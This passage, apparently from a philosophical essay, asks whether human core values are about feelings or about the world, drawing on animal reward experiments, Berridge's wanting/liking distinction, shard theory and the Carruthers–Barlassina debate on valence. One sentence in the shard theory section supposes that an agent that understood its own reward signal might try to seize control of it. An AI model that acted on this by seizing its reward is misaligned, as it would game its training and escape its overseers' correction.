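Animals also act before any need arises. In one experiment that the model reproduces, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and the same cue always came before the injection. Over eight days the drop in temperature almost disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue, before there was any chill to escape.

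### An estimate in place of the body

The definition has a practical problem. Food takes a long time to digest, but dopamine cells respond to it immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain replaces the true effect of a food, $K_t$, with an estimate, $\hat{K}_t$, based on how the food tastes, smells and feels in the mouth:

$$r(H_t,\hat{K}_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+\hat{K}_t)$$

The body still changes by the true amount, so when the estimate is wrong, the reward doesn't match the change in the animal's need. Suppose a hungry animal, 10 units short of energy, sips saccharin, and its mouth registers 4 units of sugar. It gets a reward of 64, and since its body hasn't changed, the next sip is also worth 64. If 4 units of real sugar instead go straight into its bloodstream, its drive falls by 64 but it gets no reward. Intravenous food does in fact fail to reward animals, though it nourishes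 them.

A 1969 experiment separated the two effects for water. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key that delivered water to the mouth. The green key then stopped working and a yellow one started. For half the animals, the yellow key also delivered water to the mouth, and they soon switched to it. For the others, it sent the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and they never switched. But water in the stomach still quenched thirst. When the animals got water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped, regardless of how much they had tasted.

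The same gap between estimate and need could explain some overeating. Keramati and Gutkin modeled very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward, regardless of need. If drive is the square of the shortage, the bonus has the same effect as raising the animal's ideal level by half the bonus divided by the portion size. With a bonus of 16 and portions of 4 units, the animal would behave as though its ideal level were 2 units higher.

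The model covers only rewards that affect a regulated bodily quantity. Keramati and Gutkin list social rewards among those they can't yet handle, so nobody has a drive function for love. One could imagine a setpoint for affection, where Anna estimates from Ben's smile how much affection she is getting, but his contempt determines the true amount. She would then be like an animal drinking saccharin, rewarded but not nourished. But that is an analogy, and the model provides no evidence for it.

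### Sugar without sweetness

Sugar is rewarding for more than its taste. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked the gene *trpm5* and so could not taste sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sugar water, and drinking it released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to pleasant tastes.

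The sweet-blind mice were indifferent to sugar at first. Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* reports that they came to prefer it over six days in which they were given sugar water and plain water in turn. The researchers then repeated the procedure with sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the sweet-blind mice did not. Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008) describes a final test in which both bottles held plain water, and the sweet-blind mice still drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been.

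A later experiment, reported in *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling* (Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues, 2012), shows more exactly what such mice learn. The researchers put a strong sugar solution on whichever side of the cage a sweet-blind mouse had liked less. For six days the mouse had one bottle for half an hour, sugar one day and water the next. It then had ten minutes with both. Seven mice took 76 percent of their licks from the sugar side. In six others, the researchers had damaged the insula, a part of the cortex that handles taste and signals from inside the body. Those mice took only 42 percent of their licks from the sugar side, which was not reliably different from an even split.

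The mice with damage still drank more on sugar days than on water days. Sugar affected them, but they did not connect the effect with a place. When the researchers swapped the bottles from day to day, even the undamaged mice lost most of their preference, which fell to 58 percent, again not reliably different from an even split. They couldn't recognize sugar in the mouth, so they had come to prefer one side of the cage.

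Other researchers have since traced the effect to the gut. *Learning of food preferences*, a 2021 review, describes a test in which mice could drink either glucose or a calorie-free sweetener for 48 hours. They drank similar amounts of each at first but strongly preferred the glucose by the end. Glucose placed directly in the intestine activated a group of cells in the brainstem, but the sweetener did not. The response vanished when the researchers cut the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, silencing those brainstem cells kept mice from developing a preference for sugar but left their inborn attraction to sweetness intact. Sweet taste and sugar in the gut therefore seem to act through separate circuits.

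The details of the pathway are less certain. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports that the vagus nerve responds to both sugars and sweeteners in the intestine, so activity in the nerve can't by itself explain the preference. The likely explanation is the sensor cell named in the title. Several other studies found that animals with the nerve cut below the diaphragm still learned to prefer flavors paired with glucose. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestines of mice activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine. All of this work was done in animals, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that it does not establish what determines food choice in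 children.

These findings refute the simplest sensory account, on which sugar is rewarding only because it tastes nice. But the brain doesn't reward nourishment itself either, since mice also learn to prefer MDG, a chemical relative of glucose that the gut sensor detects but the body can't burn for energy. The mice are mistaken about MDG in the same way a hungry animal is mistaken about saccharin, except that the error starts in the gut instead of the mouth. Calories also don't explain the whole pattern. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice that at first preferred a sweetener were drinking almost nothing but a fat emulsion two days later, and they made a similar switch when the alternative was sugar with the same number of calories.

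The tongue and the gut both supply *proximal* signals, meaning signals close to the senses. These signals only indicate whether a meal contains usable energy, which is a *distal* fact, meaning one further from the senses. Evolution could produce a detector for glucose in the intestine but not for being well nourished, much as it could produce one for three dark blobs but not for a loving mother.

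The experiments don't show whether the mice felt anything when sugar reached the gut. They may have felt pleasure and learned from it, or the signal may have trained them without becoming conscious. The dopamine measurements don't help answer this, since normal mice released no more dopamine for sugar than for sucralose, and the researchers had deprived all the animals of food and water beforehand.

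### Wanting something that never felt good

People usually want what they enjoy, but the brain handles wanting and enjoyment separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge measures *liking* in rats by their facial expressions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, and human babies do much the same. He measures *wanting* by how strongly a reward or a cue for it attracts the rat. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve next to food, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't appear to enjoy it more.

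In 1993, Berridge and Terry Robinson based a theory of addiction on this split. They argued that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive, so that the sight of a needle or a familiar bar triggers an intense urge even in someone who no longer gets much pleasure from the drug.

The most striking evidence comes from a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge. They taught rats that when one lever appeared, sugar was coming, and when another appeared, a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea was coming. The rats approached the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of sodium, a state they had never been in before. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it, though they had not yet tasted the salt in this new state.

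*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites an earlier study of the same effect (Tindell et al., 2009) as a sign that the brain recomputes value to suit the state of the body. A value function that only averaged past experience could not do this. Because every squirt of salt had been unpleasant, it would have given the salt lever a negative value until the rats learned otherwise.

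The homeostatic model can explain the reversal if the animal remembers what each cue predicts. For an animal that already has enough sodium, 4 units of salt would overshoot its setpoint and give a reward of −16. For one that is 10 units short, the same salt would give a reward of 64. An animal that expects salt and can sense its shortage can work this out without new experience. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to dopamine responses to salt. In Berridge's own theory, the body's current state instead amplifies a value that the animal learned earlier. Keramati and Gutkin object that this can't explain the animals that warmed up before their injections, because their temperature was still normal when the cue appeared, so nothing would have amplified the cue's value.

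On either theory, the rats pursued something that had never felt good to them. This counts against the idea that animals are drawn only to what they remember enjoying. A defender of the felt-state view could say that the rats were trying to end an unpleasant craving or somehow anticipated the pleasure. It is also unclear how much such an urge has to do with core values. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a pull toward a cue, which a person can feel strongly while wishing to be rid of it. Few people would count a smoker's urge for the next cigarette among the things she values for their own sake.

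### Finding out what something is worth

An animal choosing an action for its consequences often needs to have tried the outcome first. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine called this *incentive learning*. In experiments Balleine published in 1992, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a new kind of food. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever, which no longer delivered food. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing once they were full, unless they had previously eaten the food when full.

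The salt rats changed their behavior at once, and Balleine's rats did not. Dickinson and Balleine explain this difference by proposing that different processes control the two kinds of behavior. A cue can attract an animal directly, and the state of the body adjusts that attraction immediately. Pressing a lever for food depends on how much the animal values the food, and hunger doesn't change that value until the animal has tasted the food while hungry.

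Something similar may happen with affection. A student who has always found her mother's phone calls mildly pleasant might move abroad and feel lonely for the first time. On this account, she might not think of calling home more often until her mother happens to call one bad evening and she discovers how much better the call makes her feel. No one has run that experiment, but many people would recognize the situation.

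Dickinson and Balleine thought that in incentive learning, an animal learns what a food is worth from how much it enjoys eating it. Pleasure would then link the body's needs to the animal's deliberate choices. The insula may be involved, because rats with damage there have trouble adjusting how much they value a food, which Balleine and Dickinson attributed to poor memory for its taste.

This is the best support so far for Sotala's claim that feelings underlie what people value, but it supports the version in which feelings are a training signal. The rat enjoys the food while hungry, comes to value it more, and then presses the lever to get it. Pleasure determines how much the rat values the food, but the rat may still be seeking the food rather than the pleasure.

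### How means become ends

A hungry animal will work for a light that has regularly come before food, even though the light itself doesn't feed it. The light has become a *secondary reinforcer*. Money is the usual human example. In the homeostatic model, as in most others, the value of the food spreads back to whatever predicts it, just as the value of Ben's hug spread to the sound of his key.

John Stuart Mill thought the process could go further. He observed in *Utilitarianism* that money is worth only what it will buy, yet people come to desire it for itself, and often desire having it more than spending it. Mill was a hedonist, and he reconciled this with his theory by saying that for such people money had become part of their happiness.

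Learned value alone does not turn a means into an end. If the sound of the key has value only as a sign of a hug, it will lose that value when the hugs stop. The child in Sotala's example seems to be different, because she goes on sharing her toys after her parents stop praising her for it. Sotala suggested that the praise had changed her reward function itself, so that sharing now gives her some pleasure directly. He also suggested that evolution would allow this because things such as social status are too complicated to build into an infant's brain as rewards, but the brain could learn to find them rewarding by associating them with something simple. A researcher he spoke to said it would not surprise him if even sexual orientation began with an inborn response to a smell, which the brain then connected with the other features of people with that smell.

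The child's continued sharing does not prove that her reward function has changed. Her friends may smile when she shares, which could itself be a reward, or she may be following a rule she has never had a reason to question. Testing this would require removing every reward that sharing brings her and then telling her they were gone. If she valued sharing only as a predictor of praise or smiles, she would share less as the disappointments added up. If she were following an unexamined rule, she might keep sharing for years, but she would stop once she realized that it brought her nothing. If sharing, or her friends' enjoyment of the toys, had become a core value, she would continue even after she understood that the rewards were gone.

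### Are concepts or feelings the things people value?

In 2016, Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded before. He wanted a definition that would help people design AI systems to learn human values. He suggested that people come to value these concepts, and the situations that go with them, "for their own sake," and that the brain may record a concept's value by attaching *affect* to it, a positive or negative feeling that comes with thinking of the concept.

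In a 2019 comment, Sotala gave an example to show how a person's concepts could come to follow the rewards available. Suppose a stack of money is fifty steps in front of you, behind you, to your left, or to your right. You can reach it in all four situations, so it is useful to have a single concept for them, "money within reach." If the money is on the moon, moving it to another star makes no difference to you, so one concept, "out of reach," will do for both places.

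His 2016 paper points to DeepMind's system for playing Atari games, which did something like this. The system learned its own internal representation of each game. In Space Invaders, that representation placed screens close together or far apart according to how promising they were, even when this didn't match how similar they looked.

Affect also spreads the way a value function would. Someone attacked on a particular street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there. A person who fears snakes may start turning down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about situations where someone might suggest one. At each step, the bad feeling moves back to an earlier situation that could lead to the feared one, much as value moved from Ben's hug to his key.

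Feelings have two roles in the 2016 paper. First, emotions help to produce reward. Animals could not observe their own reproductive success, so they evolved to be rewarded for states that had usually led to it, including the emotions that accompany those states. Second, affect marks the concepts that have led to reward. The feeling is not the thing valued in either role. If Anna has come to associate "Ben loves me" with warmth, then by the 2016 definition the concept of Ben's love is among her values, and her brain uses the warmth to keep track of that concept's importance.

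Three years later, Sotala wrote that the mind optimizes for a feeling and that the states of the world people think they value are merely instrumental. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier position. He could say that people value concepts for their own sake only in the sense that they no longer think about the rewards behind them, but then "for their own sake" would mean very little. He did say in 2019 that his thinking had changed. He now pictured the mind as a set of subagents that value concepts for complicated strategic reasons, and he suspected that people never really acquire new core values.

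That suspicion drew him to Ziz's picture of a fixed core of basic desires. On this picture, a person builds a *structure* on the core, which includes reasons worked out long ago and never revisited. New information can always change the structure if it convinces the person that another arrangement would serve the core better. The girl who shares her toys, for example, would stop if she were thoroughly persuaded that sharing did nothing for her.

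The picture is hard to test because, if she carried on, one could always say she hadn't been persuaded deeply enough. His example of an athlete who builds a new identity after an injury ends her career doesn't settle the matter either. A widow may remarry and be happy, but that doesn't mean she loved her first husband only as a means to something her second husband also provides. People can lose what they valued for its own sake, grieve for it, and come to value something else.

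### Values about anything a person can think of

Steven Byrnes shares Sotala's view that inborn circuits produce reward and that reward shapes what people come to value, but he draws a different conclusion. He compares the brain to an agent that imagines courses of action and passes each one to an evaluator, which approves or rejects it. In people, the evaluator begins more or less blank, and inborn drives keep revising it throughout life. It can come to favor anything in the person's model of the world. That includes *latent variables*, which a person infers but can't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. It also includes rules, virtues and ways of behaving, as well as future outcomes.

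Byrnes draws an analogy to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go by playing against itself. Its reward depended only on winning and losing. After training, it favored certain patterns of stones that no programmer had specified. Byrnes thinks a person can come to see beauty in the cycle of life in roughly the same way, without any gene for that preference.

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope gave a similar account, which they called *shard theory*. A baby happens to grab a pouch of juice, drinks some, and gets a burst of reward from the sugar. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice, so she becomes more likely to reach for a pouch the next time she sees one. As she learns more about the world, the same tendency leads her to make plans, such as walking to the kitchen to get juice. Turner and Pope argue that she wants juice and not reward, because when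 the learning took place she had a rough idea of juice but no idea of reward, so the reward could only strengthen thoughts about juice.

A value function is by definition an estimate of future reward, but a person who follows it need not be pursuing reward, because what the estimate is for can differ from what the person is thinking about. An engineer can describe the child's brain as estimating future reward while the child is thinking about the pouch in the fridge. Reward still has some influence on her. If juice stopped being rewarding, she would probably lose interest in it after a while. Garson's reinforcement hedonism describes this kind of dependence, and he argued that it is compatible with desires about almost anything. An agent that understood its own reward signal well enough might try to seize control of it, but the child has no such plan.

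Neither account shows that core values are about the world. An adult's picture of the world includes feelings too, and someone who knows that she sometimes feels loved and sometimes doesn't can come to value the feeling. The accounts also rest mainly on reasoning about how brains probably learn. The experiments on sugar and salt fit them, but also fit theories in which the animal seeks a feeling. Byrnes, Turner and Pope have shown that a brain could rely on reward throughout and still produce a person who wants something other than reward. If they are right, Anna may have come to want Ben's love, or the feeling of it, or both, depending partly on what she was thinking about during the evenings that made her happy.

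## How feelings enter decisions

Suppose Maya's friend Tom is ill, and she can either look after him next week or take the holiday she has planned. She imagines Tom recovered, and then she imagines the beach. Both thoughts feel good, but the first feels better, so she decides to stay. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think people make a lot of their choices in roughly this way. If so, feelings are central to choice, which can make it seem that feelings are what people choose.

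The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Human Motives* (2024), used this research to build a version of motivational hedonism that escapes the usual objections, and then tried to refute it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People choose by imagining their options. Each imagined option evokes some valence, and they take the option with the best valence.
2. Valence is a felt quality of experience.
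3. Therefore, people's choices are ultimately about felt quality.

Unlike the inferential hedonism that Garson rejects, this argument doesn't require Maya to believe, at some level, that Tom's recovery will bring her pleasure. She can truthfully say that she never thought about her own future feelings, and the hedonist can agree with her.

The claim that people choose by valence is about how the brain works, so evidence can count for or against it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a hedonist could instead define a motive as something that favors pleasure or disfavors pain. Hedonism would then be trivially true, and its critics could restate their objection in other words.

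### Do people choose by valence?

People can compare things that have almost nothing in common. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short summary of his book, Carruthers gives the example of deciding whether the honey in a hive is worth the stings. If imagining the honey evokes some pleasure and imagining the stings evokes some displeasure, the brain can weigh the pleasure against the displeasure. Researchers call valence a *common currency* for this reason.

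Carruthers argued in *Valence and Value* (2018) that valence is a single natural kind, found in pains, pleasures, emotions, moods and desires. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, disagrees with him about what valence is but agrees that it is a single kind, and sets out the evidence. The same network of brain regions responds to food and money, to things people see and things they touch, and to pleasant experiences whether people have them or only imagine them. Studies of acetaminophen (paracetamol) provide further evidence. DeWall and colleagues (2010) found that it dulls emotional pain as well as physical pain, and Durso and colleagues (2015) found that it also dulls people's responses to pleasant things.

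Several studies have found that how hungry people are now affects what they choose for a later meal, when their hunger may be quite different. This mistake is easier to explain if people imagine the later meal and go by how they respond to it now than if they work out from general knowledge what they will want.

None of this shows that all choices depend on valence. The growing consensus that Carruthers (2023) describes in *On Valence* covers only intuitive choices, the kind people make without reasoning in words. He has argued elsewhere that valence underlies deliberate choices too, but that is more controversial. Even for intuitive choices, he says the option with the best valence generally wins only if it doesn't conflict with the person's existing goals. If Maya resolved last week to stay with Tom, she may stay even though the beach now feels better to imagine. A hedonist could reply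 that abandoning the goal would feel bad, and Carruthers agrees that obstacles to a goal produce negative valence, but Maya would feel bad because she already had the goal.

Some behavior doesn't depend on valence. When a hiker meets a bear, her brain rapidly evaluates how good or bad the situation is. This *appraisal* makes her feel afraid and also directly prepares her to run or freeze, so the urge to act doesn't depend on the unpleasant feeling. Carruthers thinks the split between wanting and liking found in rats is further evidence of urges that are separate from valence.

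Psychologists have used the word *valence* in more than half a dozen senses, according to Colombetti's *Appraising Valence* (2005). In the 1930s, Kurt Lewin's translators used it for the pull that an object exerts on someone, such as the pull of a tree on a child who wants to climb it. Later writers used it for the direction of behavior, toward something or away from it, and many now use it for how good or bad an emotion feels. An experiment on valence in one sense may not tell us about valence in the others. Much of the evidence that people choose by valence concerns some quantity in the brain that helps determine choice, and it doesn't establish whether that quantity is a feeling.

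### Valence as a felt quality

Carolyn Morillo and Aaron Smuts defend the view that pleasure is a quality of some experiences that is attractive in itself. On this view, the pleasure of tasting a strawberry feels good but, unlike the taste, carries no information about the strawberry or anything else.

If this is right, the thought of Tom's recovery comes with a warm glow, and the thought of the beach comes with a fainter one. Maya stays because the first glow is stronger. The glow is the same sort of thing in both cases and has nothing to do with Tom, so if the beach had produced more of it, she would have gone there. Carruthers thinks this account leads to hedonism if people always choose by valence, because a quality of their own experience is then what attracts them to any option.

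The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the glow could cause Maya's choice without being her goal, just as an advertisement can make someone want to visit Lisbon. To conclude that she is pursuing the glow, the hedonist must also assume that being moved by a pleasant quality is the same as pursuing it. That assumption is the point in dispute, though it may seem obvious to someone who thinks pleasure is attractive in itself.

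The account also has trouble with unconscious valence. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers counts the signals the gut sends to the brain after a meal of sugar or fat as unconscious pleasure. If he is right, pleasure can't simply be a way experience feels. A defender could deny that those signals are pleasure. But the signals influence which foods animals choose, so the defender would have to give up the claim that felt quality explains all such choices.

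Critics have also doubted that pleasures share any single quality, because sunbathing, for example, feels very different from drinking wine or hearing good news. Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, reply that when people describe how two pleasures differ, they mention features such as where in the body the feeling is or which sense is involved, but never the pleasantness. Pleasures could therefore still share a quality, although Barlassina and Hayward explain what pleasures have in common in another way.

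### Valence as a representation of value

Carruthers holds that valence is a perception-like representation of its object as good or bad. The pleasure of tasting a ripe strawberry represents the strawberry as good, which makes another bite seem worth taking. Carruthers compares this nonverbal representation to the sense of number that lets people and many animals see, without counting, that one group of dots is larger than another.

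Valence is a representation, so it can be wrong. For Carruthers, it is correct when it matches adaptive value, which he defines in terms of *inclusive fitness*, roughly a creature's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Eating when hungry has positive adaptive value, and tissue damage has negative adaptive value. Other things acquire valence because they have come to predict such benefits or harms. If someone eats a chicken salad and wakes up vomiting, the thought of chicken may disgust her for weeks. If a virus rather than the salad made her ill, her disgust represents chicken as bad when it is harmless.

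On this account, Maya's pleasure represents Tom's recovery as good, and she stays because his recovery seems worth bringing about. Her choice depends on valence just as much as it did on the view that valence is a feeling without an object, but now its object is Tom's recovery. Carruthers likewise accepts that anticipated pleasure moves someone to save a life, but holds that this pleasure is the rescuer's sense that saving the life is valuable in itself. He can therefore agree that people choose by valence and still believe in altruism.

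Carruthers leaves room for duty in the same way. Suppose Maya promised Tom that she would stay, and she feels displeasure when she imagines leaving. On his account, the displeasure can represent breaking the promise as bad, and she may keep the promise for that reason, without thinking about guilt. A hedonist would say that she keeps it to avoid feeling guilty.

If Maya's pleasure represents adaptive value, or what is good for her genes, her concern for Tom may look selfish. Carruthers replies that valence does not represent adaptive value *as* adaptive value. Maya isn't thinking about her genes and simply experiences Tom's recovery as good. That seems enough to make her motive altruistic, because she still wants Tom to get better, even if such desires evolved because they benefited people's genes.

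The account allows for altruism, but it doesn't show that Maya is an altruist. People can evaluate their own experiences as well as events in the world. Perhaps she was pleased that she would no longer have to worry. Her pleasure would then represent her own relief as good, and she would be pursuing that relief. Finding out whether people pursue their own relief or the good of others requires experiments on helping.

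### Valence as a command

Some philosophers think valence is more like an order than a description, a view called *imperativism*. An order such as "Close the door!" can be obeyed or disobeyed, but it can't be true or false as "The door is closed" can. The sight of an apple gives you a reason to reach for it only if you want an apple, but a toothache makes you want to act without any other desire. A command would explain this, because its function is to get someone to do something.

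Imperativists disagree about what the command is about. In *Imperative Transparency*, Martínez (2021) holds that the unpleasantness of pain is a command about the body, something like "See to it that this damage does not exist!" If we extend his idea to Maya, her pleasure is a command to bring about Tom's recovery. This does not imply hedonism, because she can obey the command only by changing something outside her own mind.

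Carruthers objects that commands of this kind belong to the urges that appraisals produce directly, such as the hiker's urge to run, and not to valence. Barlassina and Hayward object that a mild itch prompts people to scratch even when it feels neither good nor bad, so a command about the body is not enough to make an experience unpleasant. They add that severe depression can feel terrible while leaving a person with no urge except to stop feeling that way, so such a command does not seem necessary either.

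Barlassina and Hayward propose that the command concerns the experience itself. A pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!" Colin Klein had earlier suggested that one mental state commands more or less of another, but Barlassina and Hayward think the command must be part of the experience it concerns. They point out that a smoker can have a strong urge for the feeling of smoke in her throat, get that feeling, and not enjoy it. An urge for a sensation is therefore not enough to make the sensation pleasant.

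In *Loopy regulations* (2019), Barlassina and Hayward use the example of morning coffee, where the pleasure of the first sip makes you take another, which gives you more of the pleasure. On their account, Maya's pleasant thought of Tom's recovery would contain a command to get more of that kind of experience, and she would look after him to obey it. Carruthers points out that if valence also drives every decision, this account implies motivational hedonism, because people would make every decision in order to have certain experiences. Barlassina and Hayward's account comes closer than the others to Sotala's claim that parts of the mind treat feelings as the goal.

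But if Maya wants more of this experience, why doesn't she lie on the sofa and keep imagining Tom's recovery, which would be easier than nursing him? Barlassina considers the same puzzle about pizza. Imagining its taste is pleasant, yet people order one instead of continuing to imagine it. He answers that the command is for a *type* of experience, and that the brain's decision system treats real and imagined tasting as the same type. Ordering a pizza and continuing to imagine one would both satisfy the command, but only ordering answers the question "What food shall I order?"

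This works for someone choosing from a menu. It works less well if Maya asks "What shall I do next week?", because daydreaming is a possible answer. Barlassina would need to explain why people's questions so often rule out the easiest way to get the experience. Carruthers doesn't face this problem, because imagining Tom's recovery does nothing to bring it about.

The four accounts have different consequences for hedonism, even on the assumption that Maya always chooses by valence:

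| What valence is | Maya's pleasure at the thought of Tom's recovery | Does hedonism follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A felt quality | A good feeling that is not about anything | Yes, if being moved by a feeling means pursuing it |
| A representation of value | A sense that his recovery is good | No, though some of her motives may still be selfish |
| A command about the world | An instruction to help him recover | No |
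| A command about the experience | An instruction to get more of this kind of experience | Yes |

### What do people imagine when they choose?

Barlassina thinks the way people imagine the future favors his account. Someone choosing dinner imagines tasting a pizza, not just seeing it on a table. As evidence, he notes that predicting one's feelings engages brain regions also involved in remembering personal experiences and taking another point of view. The effect of current hunger on later meals also fits, because imagining a taste would use some of the same systems as tasting.

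Carruthers agrees that people imagine the future with sensory images, but he thinks they evaluate what the images represent. For example, someone who imagines a bear charging at her is frightened of the bear. This seems a good reply, because Maya has to imagine seeing or hearing Tom in order to picture him healthy. The same brain regions would probably be active whether she cared about his health or about the experience of seeing him well.

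Some people decide to die for a cause, though they can't expect to enjoy the results. Carruthers (2018) suggested that a revolutionary imagines the world after the revolution, and that it seems better to her than surviving without one. Barlassina replies that people who make such sacrifices often feel at one with their group. A review by Harvey Whitehouse (2018) found this sense of *identity fusion* among religious fundamentalists, insurgents and tribal warriors. Barlassina argues that if the revolutionary identifies with her group, she can imagine living on through it and enjoying the victory. However, identity fusion might just make her care a great deal about what happens to the group, in which case she wouldn't need to imagine any pleasure after death.

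The two also disagree about what evolution should have produced, and either could be right. Carruthers argues that natural selection favors good outcomes, whatever they feel like, so a brain that evaluates outcomes would be more useful than one that evaluates experiences. Barlassina answers that evolution modifies what is already there, and that because people already thought about the future by simulating experiences, a decision system that evaluated those simulations would have evolved more easily.

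Carruthers has two further arguments against experience-directed commands. The first is that people find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident, though seeing it is unpleasant. A command to have less of the experience should make them turn away, whereas a representation of something bad could well hold their attention, because dangers are worth knowing about. Barlassina and Hayward could reply that curiosity sometimes overrides the command, since they already allow that other motives can, as when a marathon runner endures pain to finish. Carruthers's second argument is that a command should show up in brain regions that plan actions or maintain goals, while the evidence places valence mainly elsewhere, including the orbitofrontal cortex just behind the eyes. But nobody has established that a command to change one's experience must be located where the brain plans movements, which weakens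 this argument.

Barlassina offers cases in which something seems good but the feeling is bad. In one, a saint and a general have saved a village, and the villagers are cheering them. Both are proud of what they did. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint hates hers, because a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers explains that the saint evaluates both her deed, which seems good to her, and her pride, which seems bad. Barlassina objects that she should then have mixed feelings, while in his story she feels no pleasure at all. But he stipulated that detail, and a real saint in her position might well have mixed feelings.

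In another of Barlassina's examples, a man wakes up miserable for no reason he can identify. Nothing in his life seems bad to him, so it is hard to say what his misery could represent as bad. Carruthers says that to a depressed person, blue skies and favorite music no longer seem good, and this absence itself seems bad. That fits many descriptions of depression, but it is less clear whether it fits every bad mood. Moods remain the best evidence that some valence has no object in the world.

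### Why take a painkiller for harmless pain?

Suppose you have sprained your ankle. A doctor has told you that it will heal by itself, but it still hurts, so you take a painkiller. If the pain were only a signal of damage, this would be strange, because the pill does nothing for the ankle and the signal was accurate. Philosophers call this the *killing the messenger* objection, after Plutarch's story of King Tigranes, who beheaded the messenger who brought news that the Roman general Lucullus was coming.

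Barlassina and Hayward's theory easily explains why people take painkillers. On their view, pain contains a command to have less of it, and people obey that command by taking the pill. The felt-quality account also explains this simply, since pain feels bad and people want bad feelings to stop. Theories on which pain is about the body need a longer explanation.

Martínez compares pain to spam. Even after you have done all you can for your ankle, the pain keeps demanding that you fix it. It also takes up attention, and long-lasting pain often leads to insomnia and depression. It is reasonable to silence such a demand, even if it concerns your ankle. Barlassina and Hayward had already objected that an earlier version of this reply seems to predict that people will seek relief only once they realize they can do nothing more for the injury, yet many people want the pain to stop right away.

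Martínez answers that people quickly avoid all kinds of experiences. In one study, people with a phobia of spiders spent less time looking at pictures of spiders than other people did. They look away to cope with something that seems threatening, and nobody concludes that the sight of a spider is a command to stop seeing it. Martínez thinks that people avoid pain for similar reasons, and he notes that the habit is more common in anxious patients and often makes them worse off. The comparison shows that quick avoidance doesn't have to come from a command in the experience itself. But it doesn't refute Barlassina and Hayward, because they could say that the command belongs to the fear and not to the sight of the spider.

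Carruthers could apply his explanation of the saint to someone with a sprained ankle. Just as the saint evaluates her own pride, the injured person can evaluate her own pain. The condition of her ankle and being in pain both seem bad to her, and the pill relieves the pain.

If so, the painkiller example shows that people sometimes want a feeling to stop for its own sake. The world-directed view allows for this, since it claims only that *some* core values concern external conditions. A person might take a pill just to end a headache and still want her friend to recover for his sake.

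Martínez also doubts that evolution would produce a state whose function is to end itself. He compares such a state to a machine, invented by Marvin Minsky and built by Claude Shannon, that only switched itself off when someone switched it on. Ending a pain helps an animal only if it does so by protecting or healing its body. Barlassina and Hayward argue that a general command is useful because an injured animal can't know in advance what will help. With a twisted ankle, it can try a different gait or sleeping position and keep whatever hurts less. Martínez replies that "Avoid that bodily harm!" leaves the method just as open. Choosing between these answers requires a theory of what determines a signal's object.

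### When pain is not unpleasant

Patients with *pain asymbolia* report that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them. The condition shows that the sensation of pain can occur without the unpleasantness. A theory on which pain hurts simply because it detects damage can't easily explain this, since these patients still feel the pain.

Asymbolia alone doesn't establish what valence is, because the missing part could be a felt quality, a representation of the injury as bad, or a command of either kind. Another finding gives some support to accounts on which valence is about the world. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported in 1988 that patients with asymbolia also failed to respond normally to threatening gestures. A raised fist doesn't hurt, so these patients seem to have lost more than an aversion to the sensation of pain. They may no longer register danger to their bodies as bad. Barlassina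 and Hayward could reply that the patients' fear has also lost its "Less of me!" command.

A person may also feel the unpleasantness of pain without the sensation. Markus Ploner and colleagues (1999) studied a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the parts of his brain that process bodily sensation. When they pointed a laser at his right hand, he felt a pinprick at intensities of 200 millijoules and above. In his left hand he felt no pain sensation even at 600 millijoules, but from 350 millijoules upwards he described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid. He rejected every word the researchers offered to describe it, including "hot", "burning" and "pinprick-like".

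Barlassina and Hayward conclude that only the command was left. They take the case as evidence against Klein's version, because there seems to have been no sensation for a separate command to be about, and as support for their own view that valence needs no object besides the experience itself. But Carruthers points out that they omitted a phrase when quoting the original report. The man said the feeling came from a large, vague area "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder". So something bad did seem to him to be happening in part of his body, as Carruthers's account would predict. The case still suggests that unpleasantness can occur without the usual sensation of pain, but it involves only one patient, and it doesn't favor the command "Less of me!" over the description "Something is wrong with my arm."

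### Feeling good now and wanting to feel good later

Maya feels good when she thinks of Tom's recovery. She had that feeling before she decided to look after him, so she can't be doing it to get that feeling. If she is looking after him for the sake of a feeling, it must be a later one, such as the satisfaction of seeing him well.

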